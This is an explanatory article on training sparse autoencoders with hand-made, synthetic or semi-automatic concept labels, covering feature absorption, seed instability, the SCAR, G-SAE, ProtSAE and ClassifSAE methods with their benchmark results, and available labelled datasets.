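# Hand-made, synthetic and semi-automatic concept labels for sparse autoencoders

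## What sparse autoencoders learn, and why a chosen concept needs a label

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. A language model has one list for every token (a word or a piece of a word) at every layer, and each list has hundreds or thousands of entries. Individual entries are usually hard to interpret, because a single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations to break them into units that are easier to interpret.

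People who use SAEs to audit or control a model often already have a concept in mind, such as toxic language or private data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a concept as a quality, described in ordinary language, that an input may or may not have. Standard SAE training does not guarantee a unit for the user's concept. One remedy is to train with concept labels, which record whether each example has the concept. Researchers disagree about whether those labels should come from people, purpose-made examples or other models.

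### The training objective

Write $x$ for one activation vector. The SAE's encoder turns it into a longer vector $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is called a latent, or feature. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, so a latent is either off or firing at some positive strength. Each latent has its own column in $W_{dec}$, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction loss $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ small.

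With more latents than entries in $x$, a network could copy its input and reveal nothing. Researchers therefore force most latents to stay at zero on any one input, and they usually do it in one of two ways. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the latents' strengths to the loss:

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes firing. The decoder columns have to keep length 1 here, or training could shrink the penalty by making the columns long and the strengths tiny. A top-k SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction loss alone, without a penalty. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that a latent in a top-k SAE can therefore have a positive score and still stay off, because others scored higher.

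Both losses depend on the activations and the SAE's own weights, and on nothing else. No term refers to a concept.

### Two concepts that always occur together

Suppose that a model stores two concepts, legal language and formal tone, along perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$, and that in the training text they always occur together at strength 1. Every activation that carries them is then $x = u + v$.

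An SAE could give each concept its own latent. Both latents then fire at 1, the reconstruction is exact, and the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. It could instead use a single merged latent that points along $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and fires at $\sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction is still exact, but the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$, so training tends to produce the merged latent. A top-k SAE with $k=1$ must merge the two concepts. With $k=2$, both versions reconstruct exactly, but if the activation also contained other concepts, merging would free a slot for one of them.

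A LessWrong post, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested a similar case. Its toy data always combined one of two "x" features with one of two "y" features. Of the five SAEs in its first experiment, only one recovered any original feature, and everything else they learned was a combination. Commenters objected that nothing in the data reflected the features the experimenters had in mind, so the SAEs had not failed. That seems right, and it is also why a chosen concept needs a label. A person may care about the difference between legal language and formal tone even when the training data give an SAE no reason to separate them.

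We now reserve one latent, $z_1$, for formal tone and add a label term $\mu(z_1-y)^2$ to the loss, where $y$ is 1 for formal texts and 0 for others. This does not help on the data so far, because labels for formal tone and legal language would be identical on every example. The label starts to matter once the data include texts that are formal but not legal, for which $x = v$.

Without the label term, the cheapest solution for the enlarged data has one latent along $v$, which fires only on the non-legal formal texts, and a merged latent for the legal ones. The "formal tone" latent is silent on legal prose, all of which is formal. With the label term, that silence has a price. Suppose the formal-tone latent keeps the direction $v$ and fires at strength $t$ on legal texts, while the other latent adapts to supply whatever is missing. Each legal text then costs

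$$\lambda\left(t + \sqrt{1+(1-t)^2}\right) + \mu(1-t)^2.$$

At $\mu = 0$ the minimum is at $t=0$, where the latent never activates, and it stays there until $\mu$ passes about $0.15\lambda$. The best value of $t$ is about 0.66 at $\mu=\lambda$ and about 0.91 at $\mu = 5\lambda$, by which point the other latent represents almost entirely legal language. So the label can move the optimum, but only gradually, and only if the labelled examples include cases where one concept appears without the other. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) trains SAEs with a label term of this general kind.

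### Splitting and absorption

The formal-tone latent that does not fire on legal text has a counterpart in real language models. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They studied a concept with an undisputed answer, the first letter of a token, in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B model. One latent seemed to detect "starts with S" and did reasonably well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81. But on the token "short", a latent specific to that word fired instead, and its direction contained a component of "starts with S".

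Chanin and colleagues tested whether this component mattered by switching off the "short" latent, which reduced the model's preference for the right letter. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent beforehand, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This showed that the first-letter information had moved into the narrower "short" latent.

They isolated the cause in a toy experiment, training an SAE with four latents on activations built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when the features fired independently. But when the researchers made one feature fire only alongside another, the broader feature's latent stopped firing wherever the narrower feature was present. They also found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, more often in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption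 because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or where the main latent fires weakly.

Feature splitting is a milder problem, in which a concept with one latent in a small SAE may have several in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues, for example, found one latent for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". A user can recombine those two, but recombining latents is harder when no general latent remains. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate latents for commas and question marks with none for punctuation. Demian Till, in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argues that a wider SAE may use its extra latents for finer combinations of common concepts and leave a rare concept with no latent at all.

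*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a fault caused by an SAE having too few latents for the features in the data, rather than by sparsity. The squared-error loss then favors reconstructing several correlated features imperfectly over reconstructing one well, so a latent mixes them. In some cases, a stronger L1 penalty does nothing to prevent this. Better objectives can reduce these faults without labels, but they don't let anyone choose which concepts the latents represent. *C²R* (2026), for instance, adds a term that encourages the SAE to use the same latents consistently across examples, and reports much less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

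### Different random starts, different features

SAE training starts from random weights, which affect the features the SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They matched each latent in one SAE to a latent in the other and counted the pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too (identical directions score 1, directions at right angles 0). In SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared, compared with 42% in SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, roughly 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run.

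Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but it appeared with one seed and not with another. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than top-k SAEs.

Later work makes the instability look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on the small language model GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. Their SAEs were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's and they compared only decoder directions, so the figures are not directly comparable. The latents that almost never reappeared responded mostly to surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them hardly affected the reconstruction. As a group, these unstable latents covered much the same region of activation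 space in every run, as if each SAE had divided that region differently. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest one reason. Models seem to store concepts such as temperature or the days of the week along curves, and many different sets of straight directions can cover a curve equally well.

Some of the variation may come from the encoder, which estimates the latents in a single pass. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced that pass with a separate optimization for each activation. On artificial data with known features, their method recovered nearly all the features in all 16 settings. A standard top-k SAE's directions had an average similarity to the true ones of 0.98 with 3,072 true features, but only 0.18 with 12,288. On real vision and language models, their method's feature directions agreed 17.6% more between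 runs than the average for six kinds of SAE.

Agreement between runs is useful, but it does not guarantee that any latent matches a chosen concept. In the example of legal language and formal tone, every run could learn the same latent that merges the two.

### The impossibility theorem

Research on disentanglement, an older field, had already met this problem. It aims to learn representations in which each entry tracks one underlying factor of the data, such as the shape or colour of an object in a picture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this is impossible without labels or further assumptions.

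Their theorem concerns factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, with $d > 1$, that are statistically independent and have a probability density. For any such factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but almost everywhere each entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$. If one process generates pictures from $z$, a second process can start from the scrambled factors $f(z)$, undo the scrambling, and generate pictures with the same distribution. A representation that is disentangled for one process is entangled for the other, and no method can determine from the pictures alone which process produced them.

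The theorem covers arbitrary generating processes. Locatello and colleagues noted that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit, so the theorem does not rule out success in practice. They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

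The theorem does not carry over directly to SAEs, because a latent that is exactly zero most of the time has no probability density, and concepts in text are far from independent (though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors). More importantly, an SAE assumes that activations are sums of fixed directions and that few directions are active at once. These are strong assumptions of the kind the theorem leaves room for, and recovery is possible when they hold strictly enough. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the true features when they are extremely sparse.

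*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives broader conditions under which two SAEs must learn nearly the same features, apart from order and sign. The reconstruction must be good, directions that fire together must be nearly at right angles, the data must be varied enough, and no two latents can always fire together. In the original example, separate latents for legal language and formal tone would violate the last condition, so the guarantee does not cover them. Nelson and colleagues also define success as agreement between training runs, because nobody can check whether features match a model's "true" concepts without knowing what those concepts are.

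So the formal impossibility result is weaker for SAEs than people sometimes imply, but its practical lesson still applies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that several sparse decompositions can score about equally well, so a good score does not prove that a latent matches a concept. Identifying the concept requires information beyond the activations. A concept label provides this most directly, but it is not the only option. Disentanglement researchers turned to weak supervision, such as pairs of images known to show the same object, and *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) recommends that SAE researchers do the same.

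### A comparison with known concepts

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (August 2026) measured reconstruction and concept matching separately. They generated sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" from 77 occupations and five verbs, so the concepts in each sentence (actor as subject, for example) were known in advance. On each of six models they trained a top-k SAE and a supervised SAE, whose loss has an extra term that ties latents to those concepts. Reconstruction is the share of variance explained, where 1 is perfect. Concept match is the probability that a latent fires more strongly on a sentence with its concept than on one without it, so guessing would score 50%.

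| Model | Reconstruction, top-k | Reconstruction, supervised | Concept match, top-k | Concept match, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980 | 0.968 | 72.5% | 99.99% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989 | 0.987 | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979 | 0.965 | 80.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.998 | 94.1% | 99.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.984 | 0.989 | 94.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990 | 0.991 | 97.9% | 99.5% |

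Reconstruction quality does not show how well an SAE matches the chosen concepts. On ModernBERT, the top-k SAE reconstructed the activations slightly better than the supervised SAE but matched the concepts far worse. On GPT-OSS-20B, the gap in concept match was under two points, so an unsupervised SAE sometimes matches concepts nearly as well as a supervised one.

The test favours the supervised SAEs because Zhang and McCoy scored them on the same concepts they had trained them on, and they note that lower scores for top-k are to be expected. The sentences are also very simple, and every label is correct. The result establishes that perfect labels can secure a match between a feature and a chosen concept with little or no loss in reconstruction, but real labels are seldom perfect.

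### Kinds of label and kinds of coverage

Labels differ in how much text they describe. Some mark the single token where a concept occurs, as with the first letters that Chanin and colleagues studied, while others record only that it occurs somewhere in a passage. An SAE works on one token at a time, so anyone training with passage labels must decide which token's latents the label applies to, or how to combine the latents from all the tokens.

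They also differ in origin:

- A hand label comes from a person, either directly or through an existing annotated dataset, such as a collection of tweets that people have marked as happy or not.
- A synthetic label is known in advance because someone produced the example to show the concept or to lack it. Zhang and McCoy's sentences carry labels of this kind, as do texts that a language model writes to order.
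- Machine annotation is a model's judgement of a text or image that already exists. When people choose the concepts, check samples or correct the errors, the process is semi-automatic labelling.

Any of these labels can be incomplete. Positive-only labels record some concepts as present and leave the rest unknown. A news article tagged "taxation" may also discuss inflation, and a training procedure that treats untagged concepts as absent would then penalize a latent for correctly activating on inflation.

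A labelled SAE's coverage can mean three things. The first is how many of the concepts a user cares about have their own latent. The second is the share of a concept's occurrences that its latent detects. The "starts with S" latent, for example, missed the word "short". The third is the share of the model's output that the latents account for, which researchers can estimate by feeding the reconstruction back into the model and measuring how much worse its predictions become. An SAE can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a latent that detects every instance of toxic language adds one concept to the first count but may account for almost none of what the model does on ordinary text.

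## The case for hand labels on a few chosen concepts

An ordinary SAE trains without labels, but an auditor still needs them to find the latent for a particular concept, if the SAE has one. The auditor usually runs labelled examples through the SAE and checks which of its tens of thousands of latents best separates examples with the concept from those without it.

Supporters of hand labels argue for reserving a latent for each concept before training starts, then training that latent on the labels. The auditor then knows which latent to inspect and has already decided how broad the concept should be. The argument is strongest for a handful of concepts, because labelling hundreds by hand takes a lot of work.

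### SCAR: one reserved latent

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) tried this with one concept at a time in *SCAR*, short for sparse conditioned autoencoder. They trained each SAE on the output of one component of block 25 in Llama 3 8B. For every token, the encoder gives each of 24,576 latents a score $h_i$, and top-k keeps the highest 2,048.

The latent with score $h_0$ belongs to the chosen concept. Training minimizes the sum of a reconstruction term and a label term:

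$$L = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2} - \big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big], \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h_0}}.$$

The sigmoid function turns the score $h_0$ into $p$, a value between 0 and 1. The term in brackets, with its minus sign, is the binary cross-entropy between $p$ and the label $y$. When the concept is present ($y=1$), the loss is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1. SCAR computes this term before top-k, so every token trains the reserved latent, including tokens where the latent's score is not among the top 2,048.

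Härle and colleagues copied each passage's label to all its tokens, so a word like "the" counts as toxic in one passage and harmless in another. They expected such cases to average out, and cross-entropy does work roughly that way. If a share $q$ of the tokens with a given activation carry the label 1, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability $p$ equals $q$. On balanced data, a token that reveals nothing about toxicity should therefore score near 0.5, not near 0. But a token's activation also reflects the words before it, so "the" in the middle of an insult can still score high.

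Not all of these labels were made by hand. The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, an automatic classifier. The label for Shakespearean style only records whether a passage is Shakespeare's original or a modern translation. For unsafe content, the researchers took the majority vote of five labels per text. The experiments are better evidence for training on labels than for having people write them.

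The reserved latent fired more strongly on texts with higher toxicity scores, including those in ToxicChat, a dataset that Härle and colleagues had kept out of training. In an SAE trained without the label term, even the best latent's activation hardly changed with toxicity. A decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no tests on individual latents) also needed up to 98% fewer nodes to reach an F1 score of 0.9 with SCAR's latents than with that SAE's.

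To steer the model, SCAR multiplies $h_0$ by a chosen factor and passes on the altered reconstruction in place of the original output. A factor of −100 lowered the toxicity of the model's continuations by about 15% on average, and by up to 30% for the most toxic prompts, without a noticeable effect on standard benchmarks. When the researchers steered with the ordinary SAE's latent, in either direction, the model produced single characters repeated over and over. Perspective API rated this text as harmless, so the measured toxicity fell there too.

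### G-SAE: many reserved latents

A year later, Härle and colleagues extended the method to several concepts at once and called the result the guided SAE, or G-SAE. Its input is the residual stream after block 3 or block 11. The residual stream is the running total to which each block of the model adds its output. G-SAE has the same number of latents as SCAR and keeps the same number of scores.

In G-SAE the sigmoid comes after top-k and applies to all the latents, so that each has a value $f_i$ between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), on the same scale as the labels. Read literally, the published formula would give every discarded latent a value of 0.5, because that is the sigmoid of zero. The code presumably applies the sigmoid only to the scores that survive. With $C$ concepts, the first $C$ latents are reserved, and the label term is their average cross-entropy:

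$$L_c = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\big[\,y_i\log f_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-f_i)\,\big].$$

Härle and colleagues add $L_c$ to the reconstruction term with equal weight. Because $L_c$ is an average, each concept's labels have less influence as more concepts are added.

For detection, a user reads off $f_i$. For steering, the SAE itself plays no part while the model is writing. The user takes the concept's decoder column $d$, rescales it to the length of the current activation, and adds a multiple of it:

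$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|d\|}\,d.$$

Setting $\alpha=-0.4$ subtracts a vector 40% as long as the activation. To suppress several concepts at once, G-SAE also multiplies each concept's vector by $f_i$, which shrinks the vectors for concepts missing from the text to zero or nearly zero.

The experiments covered 26 concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as names, phone numbers and passport numbers. The privacy labels mark individual words, so only the toxicity and Shakespeare labels had to be copied across a passage.

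### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

To compare G-SAE with an ordinary SAE, Härle and colleagues devised the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which measures how concentrated a concept is in a single latent. It combines three quantities taken from decision trees that classify labelled texts by their latents.

Capacity, $a_0$, is the accuracy of the best single latent. The local score is $2(a_0-a_1)$, where $a_1$ is the accuracy of the best remaining latent after the top one has gone. If one latent holds the whole concept, accuracy drops to the chance level of 0.5. The global score is 1 minus the average accuracy gained by letting the tree grow deeper and use more latents. The three combine as

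$$\mathrm{FMS} = a_0 \times \frac{\text{local}+\text{global}}{2}.$$

Härle and colleagues illustrate this with an SAE that the research group EleutherAI trained on Llama 3 8B without labels. Its best latent reached an accuracy of 0.75. Without that latent, the next best reached 0.70, so the local score is $2 \times 0.05 = 0.10$. Deeper trees raised accuracy by 0.21 on average, so the global score is 0.79. The result is $0.75 \times (0.10+0.79)/2 \approx 0.33$. The published figure is 0.34, probably because it is the mean of the SAE's scores on the three datasets (0.37, 0.42 and 0.24).

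If no latent, alone or in combination, can detect a concept, the FMS is still 0.25. Capacity is then 0.5, the local score is 0, and the global score is a perfect 1 because extra latents add nothing. Scores in the high 0.20s are therefore worse than they look. Härle and colleagues also tried combining the local and global scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero whenever either score is zero, but preferred the ordinary mean because it is less sensitive to noise.

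Researchers disagree on how to measure monosemanticity. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) see the need for concept labels as the main limitation of the FMS. They propose a label-free score based on whether the inputs that activate a latent also activate the same other latents. This saves the work of labelling, but an auditor could not conclude from a high score that the latent matches the auditor's own concept.

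### How much the labels helped

Härle and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE and a G-SAE on each dataset. Each table cell gives the ordinary SAE's result, followed by the G-SAE's.

| Data | Capacity | Local score | Global score | FMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 → 0.78 | 0.00 → 0.14 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.26 → 0.37 |
| Shakespeare | 0.69 → 0.89 | 0.02 → 0.34 | 0.80 → 0.95 | 0.28 → 0.57 |
| Privacy (24 concepts) | 0.71 → 0.91 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.74 → 0.94 | 0.28 → 0.62 |
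| Average | 0.70 → 0.86 | 0.02 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.90 | 0.27 → 0.52 |

For each of the 26 concepts, the most informative latent in G-SAE was the one reserved for that concept. The ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of one supervised latent, and more than 750 for usernames, phone numbers and IP addresses. In a test text containing the username "20jey.malov", the ordinary SAE's latents for usernames and email addresses either both fired on the username or both stayed off, whereas in G-SAE only the username latent fired. Some overlap remained between neighbouring concepts, such as first and last names.

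Much of this is expected, since G-SAE is trained for what the FMS measures. The local scores are more informative, and they are modest. Their average of 0.29 means that removing the supervised latent lowers accuracy by about 15 points, to just over 0.7, which is about the accuracy of the ordinary SAE's best latent. So the labels gave each concept a strong latent of its own but did not remove the concept from the other latents.

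The gain was smallest for toxicity, and Härle and colleagues attribute this to how broad the concept is. The supervised latent fired throughout abusive sentences, while the next-best latent fired only on swear words and still detected most of the toxic texts. They suggest splitting toxicity into narrower concepts such as profanity and hate speech, which would require more labels.

The ordinary SAEs in this comparison were also weak baselines, because they were trained only on the small concept datasets. EleutherAI's SAE, trained on 8.5 billion tokens of general text without any labels, scored 0.42 on toxicity, higher than G-SAE's 0.37. The comparison is rough, since the two differ in more than their training data. G-SAE still scored much higher on Shakespeare (0.57 against 0.37) and privacy (0.62 against 0.24).

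### The cost in reconstruction

A supervised latent is less useful if the SAE around it no longer represents the model well. Härle and colleagues scored how well the model predicts text from the reconstructed activations, where 1 means no loss. Their G-SAEs scored 0.81 on toxicity, 0.69 on Shakespeare and 0.69 on privacy. The labels did not cause these low scores, because the ordinary SAEs they trained alongside did about as well on toxicity and worse on the other two, but EleutherAI's SAE scored 0.991.

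They therefore also tried adding labels to that finished SAE, which took only a few million tokens of extra training. The table shows the results at one of the two learning rates they tried.

| Data | FMS before | FMS after 25 passes | FMS after 100 passes | Prediction score before | After 25 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.976 |
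| Shakespeare | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.977 |
| Privacy | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.991 | 0.950 | 0.897 |

Härle and colleagues describe general performance as comparable before and after. That is fair for toxicity and Shakespeare, but for privacy the shortfall from a perfect score grew from 0.009 to 0.103 after 100 passes. Most of the gain in FMS came in the first 25 passes. The larger shortfall may be because privacy was the only case with many concepts at once, though the data also differ in other ways.

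None of these SAEs is both highly monosemantic and nearly lossless. The G-SAE with the privacy score of 0.62 predicts text poorly, and the fine-tuned SAE that predicts text better scored only 0.33.

### Steering results

For steering, Härle and colleagues compared G-SAE with an ordinary SAE and four other methods. Two of these, Model Arithmetic and PreADD, combine the model's predictions under different prompts. The other two, ICV and DiffVec, compute a vector from labelled examples and add it to the activations. The success rate is the average of two scores, one for the concept and one for language quality.

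| Goal | No steering | Model Arithmetic | PreADD | ICV | DiffVec | Ordinary SAE | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| More Shakespearean | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Both at once | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Fewer privacy violations | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

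G-SAE came first or tied for first everywhere, and a language model judge also tended to choose G-SAE's continuations in direct comparisons. Most margins are small. DiffVec came within a point of G-SAE on toxicity, using vectors built from 120 samples, and matched it on the combined task, using vectors built from 45.

The grading also favours G-SAE on two of the concepts. Perspective API supplied the toxicity labels and also graded the toxicity results, and a classifier trained on the same Shakespeare dataset graded the style results. The privacy result is the most convincing because a separate tool counted the violations and G-SAE's lead over DiffVec was widest there.

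In further tests, G-SAE steering reduced toxicity by 86% to 93% in four models from the Llama and Gemma families. Grammar and spelling got worse by about 1% in three of them, but by 12% in the largest, Llama 3 70B.

### The missing probe

Neither SCAR nor G-SAE tests detection against a plain probe trained on the same labels. This matters because a reserved latent is nearly a probe already. In SCAR, $h_0$ is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, and the label term trains it with cross-entropy. This is logistic regression, the standard kind of probe, except that the reconstruction term also affects the weights. A plain probe minimizes cross-entropy alone, so the reserved latent cannot achieve a lower cross-entropy on the training data. It could still do better on new texts if the reconstruction term happened to prevent overfitting, but that would have to be tested.

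Peng and colleagues argue that an SAE's latents hold less information about a concept than the activations do, because the SAE computes its latents from the activations and its reconstruction is imperfect.

Results with even simpler methods suggest that the missing baseline would have been strong. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compares ways of building a single feature for a concept chosen in advance, on 15 tasks and ten language models. One method takes pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, such as "he" and "she" in the same sentence, and averages the differences between their activations. This average detected concepts best overall, ahead of a small trained encoder and decoder and of ordinary pretrained SAEs. Directions computed from gradients (how the model's loss responds to small changes inside it) worked better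 for changing the model's behaviour. Drechsel and Herbold discuss SCAR and G-SAE as related work but did not test them.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a similar test on ten concepts in Google's Gemma 2 9B. An AI agent wrote 25 sentences for each concept, in pairs that differed as little as possible. The difference between the average activations gave a direction that detected the concept better than the matching latent of an ordinary SAE. In steering, the text's relevance to the concept scored 0.78 with the direction and 0.42 with the latent.

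The results for SCAR and G-SAE show that labels improve an SAE. They don't show whether someone who already has labels, and only wants to detect or steer one concept, gains anything from training an SAE. The better argument for a reserved latent is that the SAE also decomposes the rest of the activation. A toxicity probe gives one number. With an SAE, an auditor can also see which other latents are active on the same token and check whether the supervised latent contributes to the reconstruction.

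### Expert labels for proteins

Few text datasets have labels as good as those available in biology, and work in biology also provides the comparison with a probe. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues worked with ESM2-15B, a model that learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. Their protein function labels came from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, and covered 77,647 proteins.

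G-SAE uses the same weights for concept prediction and reconstruction, but ProtSAE separates them. It trains a linear probe on the labels to predict whether each concept is present. The reserved latent then takes its direction from the probe, and the reconstruction loss can change only the vector's length. When Liu and colleagues let the reconstruction loss change the direction as well, reconstruction improved slightly but concept prediction became much worse, so the two aims conflict, at least for proteins.

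ProtSAE also found that the SAE tended to reconstruct activations mostly from its unlabelled latents, so a labelled latent could detect its concept accurately and still be useless for steering. ProtSAE therefore raises a labelled latent to at least the average level of the unlabelled ones whenever the probe assigns its concept a probability above one half. This brings nearly all the predicted concepts into the reconstruction, but it also makes it less clear whether the labels reveal structure in the model or impose it.

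Biologists have also recorded how the concepts relate to one another. For instance, a protein that binds iron necessarily binds a metal. ProtSAE has an extra loss term for such rules, so a label for one concept provides information about others. Without this term, both prediction and reconstruction got worse.

ProtSAE and a linear probe on the raw activations predicted protein functions about equally well. ProtSAE scored higher on the best achievable F-measure (0.579 to 0.537) and on AUC, which measures how well a method ranks proteins with a function above those without it (0.797 to 0.751). The probe scored higher on AUPR, which penalizes false alarms more heavily when a function is rare (0.522 to 0.487), and the two tied on a fourth measure. The best ordinary SAE scored much lower than both, with 0.444, 0.565 and 0.379 on the first three measures. Supervision thus recovered most of what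 an ordinary SAE loses. It is less clear that the SAE added anything to the probe, since ProtSAE also learned from the biologists' rules.

Liu and colleagues then hid half of each of several protein sequences and had the model fill in the gaps while they activated the latent for a chosen concept. The new proteins resembled natural ones with the corresponding function more closely than proteins generated without the intervention did. One protein, steered towards switching genes off, had a structure very similar to that of a natural protein with that function, although only 30% of its sequence matched.

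### Task labels instead of concept labels

Many organisations have no labels for individual concepts but do have a model that sorts texts into categories. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, use those categories as supervision. Their method, ClassifSAE, trains an SAE together with a small classifier that takes only one block of the latents as input. The classifier is trained to predict the category the language model assigned, so task-relevant information collects in that block. A penalty also discourages each latent from firing on more than 10% of the texts.

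ClassifSAE uses the model's own answers as labels, so nobody has to annotate concepts. On news articles, it found separate latents for technology companies and for cybersecurity and spam, although the labels name only broad categories.

Le Bail and colleagues tested ClassifSAE on four classification tasks and seven language models, extracting 20 concepts each time. They judged how coherent a latent's meaning was by measuring how similar the sentences that activated it were to each other. Averaged over the tasks, ClassifSAE scored highest on six of the seven models, and an older method, ConceptSHAP, was slightly ahead on Llama 8B. They also switched off each latent and counted how often the model changed its answer on texts where that latent had been active. With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this happened 12% of the time for ClassifSAE and 9% for an ordinary SAE. HI-Concept, which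 trains directly for this kind of influence, reached 26%, but its concepts were much less coherent and it took four times as long to train.

The main attraction of a reserved latent is knowing in advance what it will mean. ClassifSAE doesn't offer this, because its labels determine only which block of latents holds the task-relevant concepts. An auditor who wants a latent for cybersecurity still has to look through the 20 latents in the block and may not find one.

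## What hand labels cost and which concepts they leave out

Härle and colleagues acknowledge that G-SAE needs labels during training instead of during use, which is a problem when labelled data are scarce. They say supervision quickly becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows, and suggest synthetic or semi-automatic annotation to reduce the manual work. Their largest experiment supervised 24 concepts at once. Some hand-labelled datasets cover far more, and several of the teams that built them reported the resources this required.

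### The concept sets that exist

Few labelled concept sets are available for text. In *Atlas*, Monson, Azim and Adebayo (2025) looked for sets that could supervise a general language model. They judged the existing supervised sets high in quality but too narrow, because most cover a single task such as sentiment or toxicity.

One of the broader sets is BERT ConceptNet, from *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers sorted words from news articles into 1,000 clusters by their activations in BERT, an early language model from Google. Annotators examined 279 of the clusters, decided whether each had a meaning, and gave the meaningful ones labels such as "ice hockey". According to *ConceptX* (2022), six linguists did this work. They could produce nearly a million labelled instances because each decision covered a whole cluster. In law, *CUAD*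 (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) labels the kinds of contract clause that lawyers look for, such as a ban on disparaging the other party.

Image datasets are larger. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) had crowd workers mark everyday objects in photographs. In *LVIS*, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) set out to label some of the same photographs with a much bigger vocabulary. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes Broden, which merges five older datasets, including part of the scene collection ADE20K. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) counts 584 objects and 468 types of scene in Broden, but only 47 textures and 11 colours. The textures come from a specialist dataset by Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2015), in *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation*. Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues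 (2023) made a similar specialist dataset for dermatology terms in *SkinCon*.

| Dataset | Concepts | Material | Who assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT ConceptNet | 174 | 997,195 word instances | Linguists |
| CUAD | 41 | 13,101 clauses from 510 contracts | Law students, checked by lawyers |
| COCO | 91 | 328,000 photographs | Crowd workers |
| LVIS | Over 1,000 | 164,000 photographs (planned) | Crowd workers |
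| ADE20K | About 3,000 | 25,000 images | One expert |
| Broden | 1,197 | 63,305 images | Various people; a program for the colours |
| Describable Textures | 47 | 5,640 images | Crowd workers |
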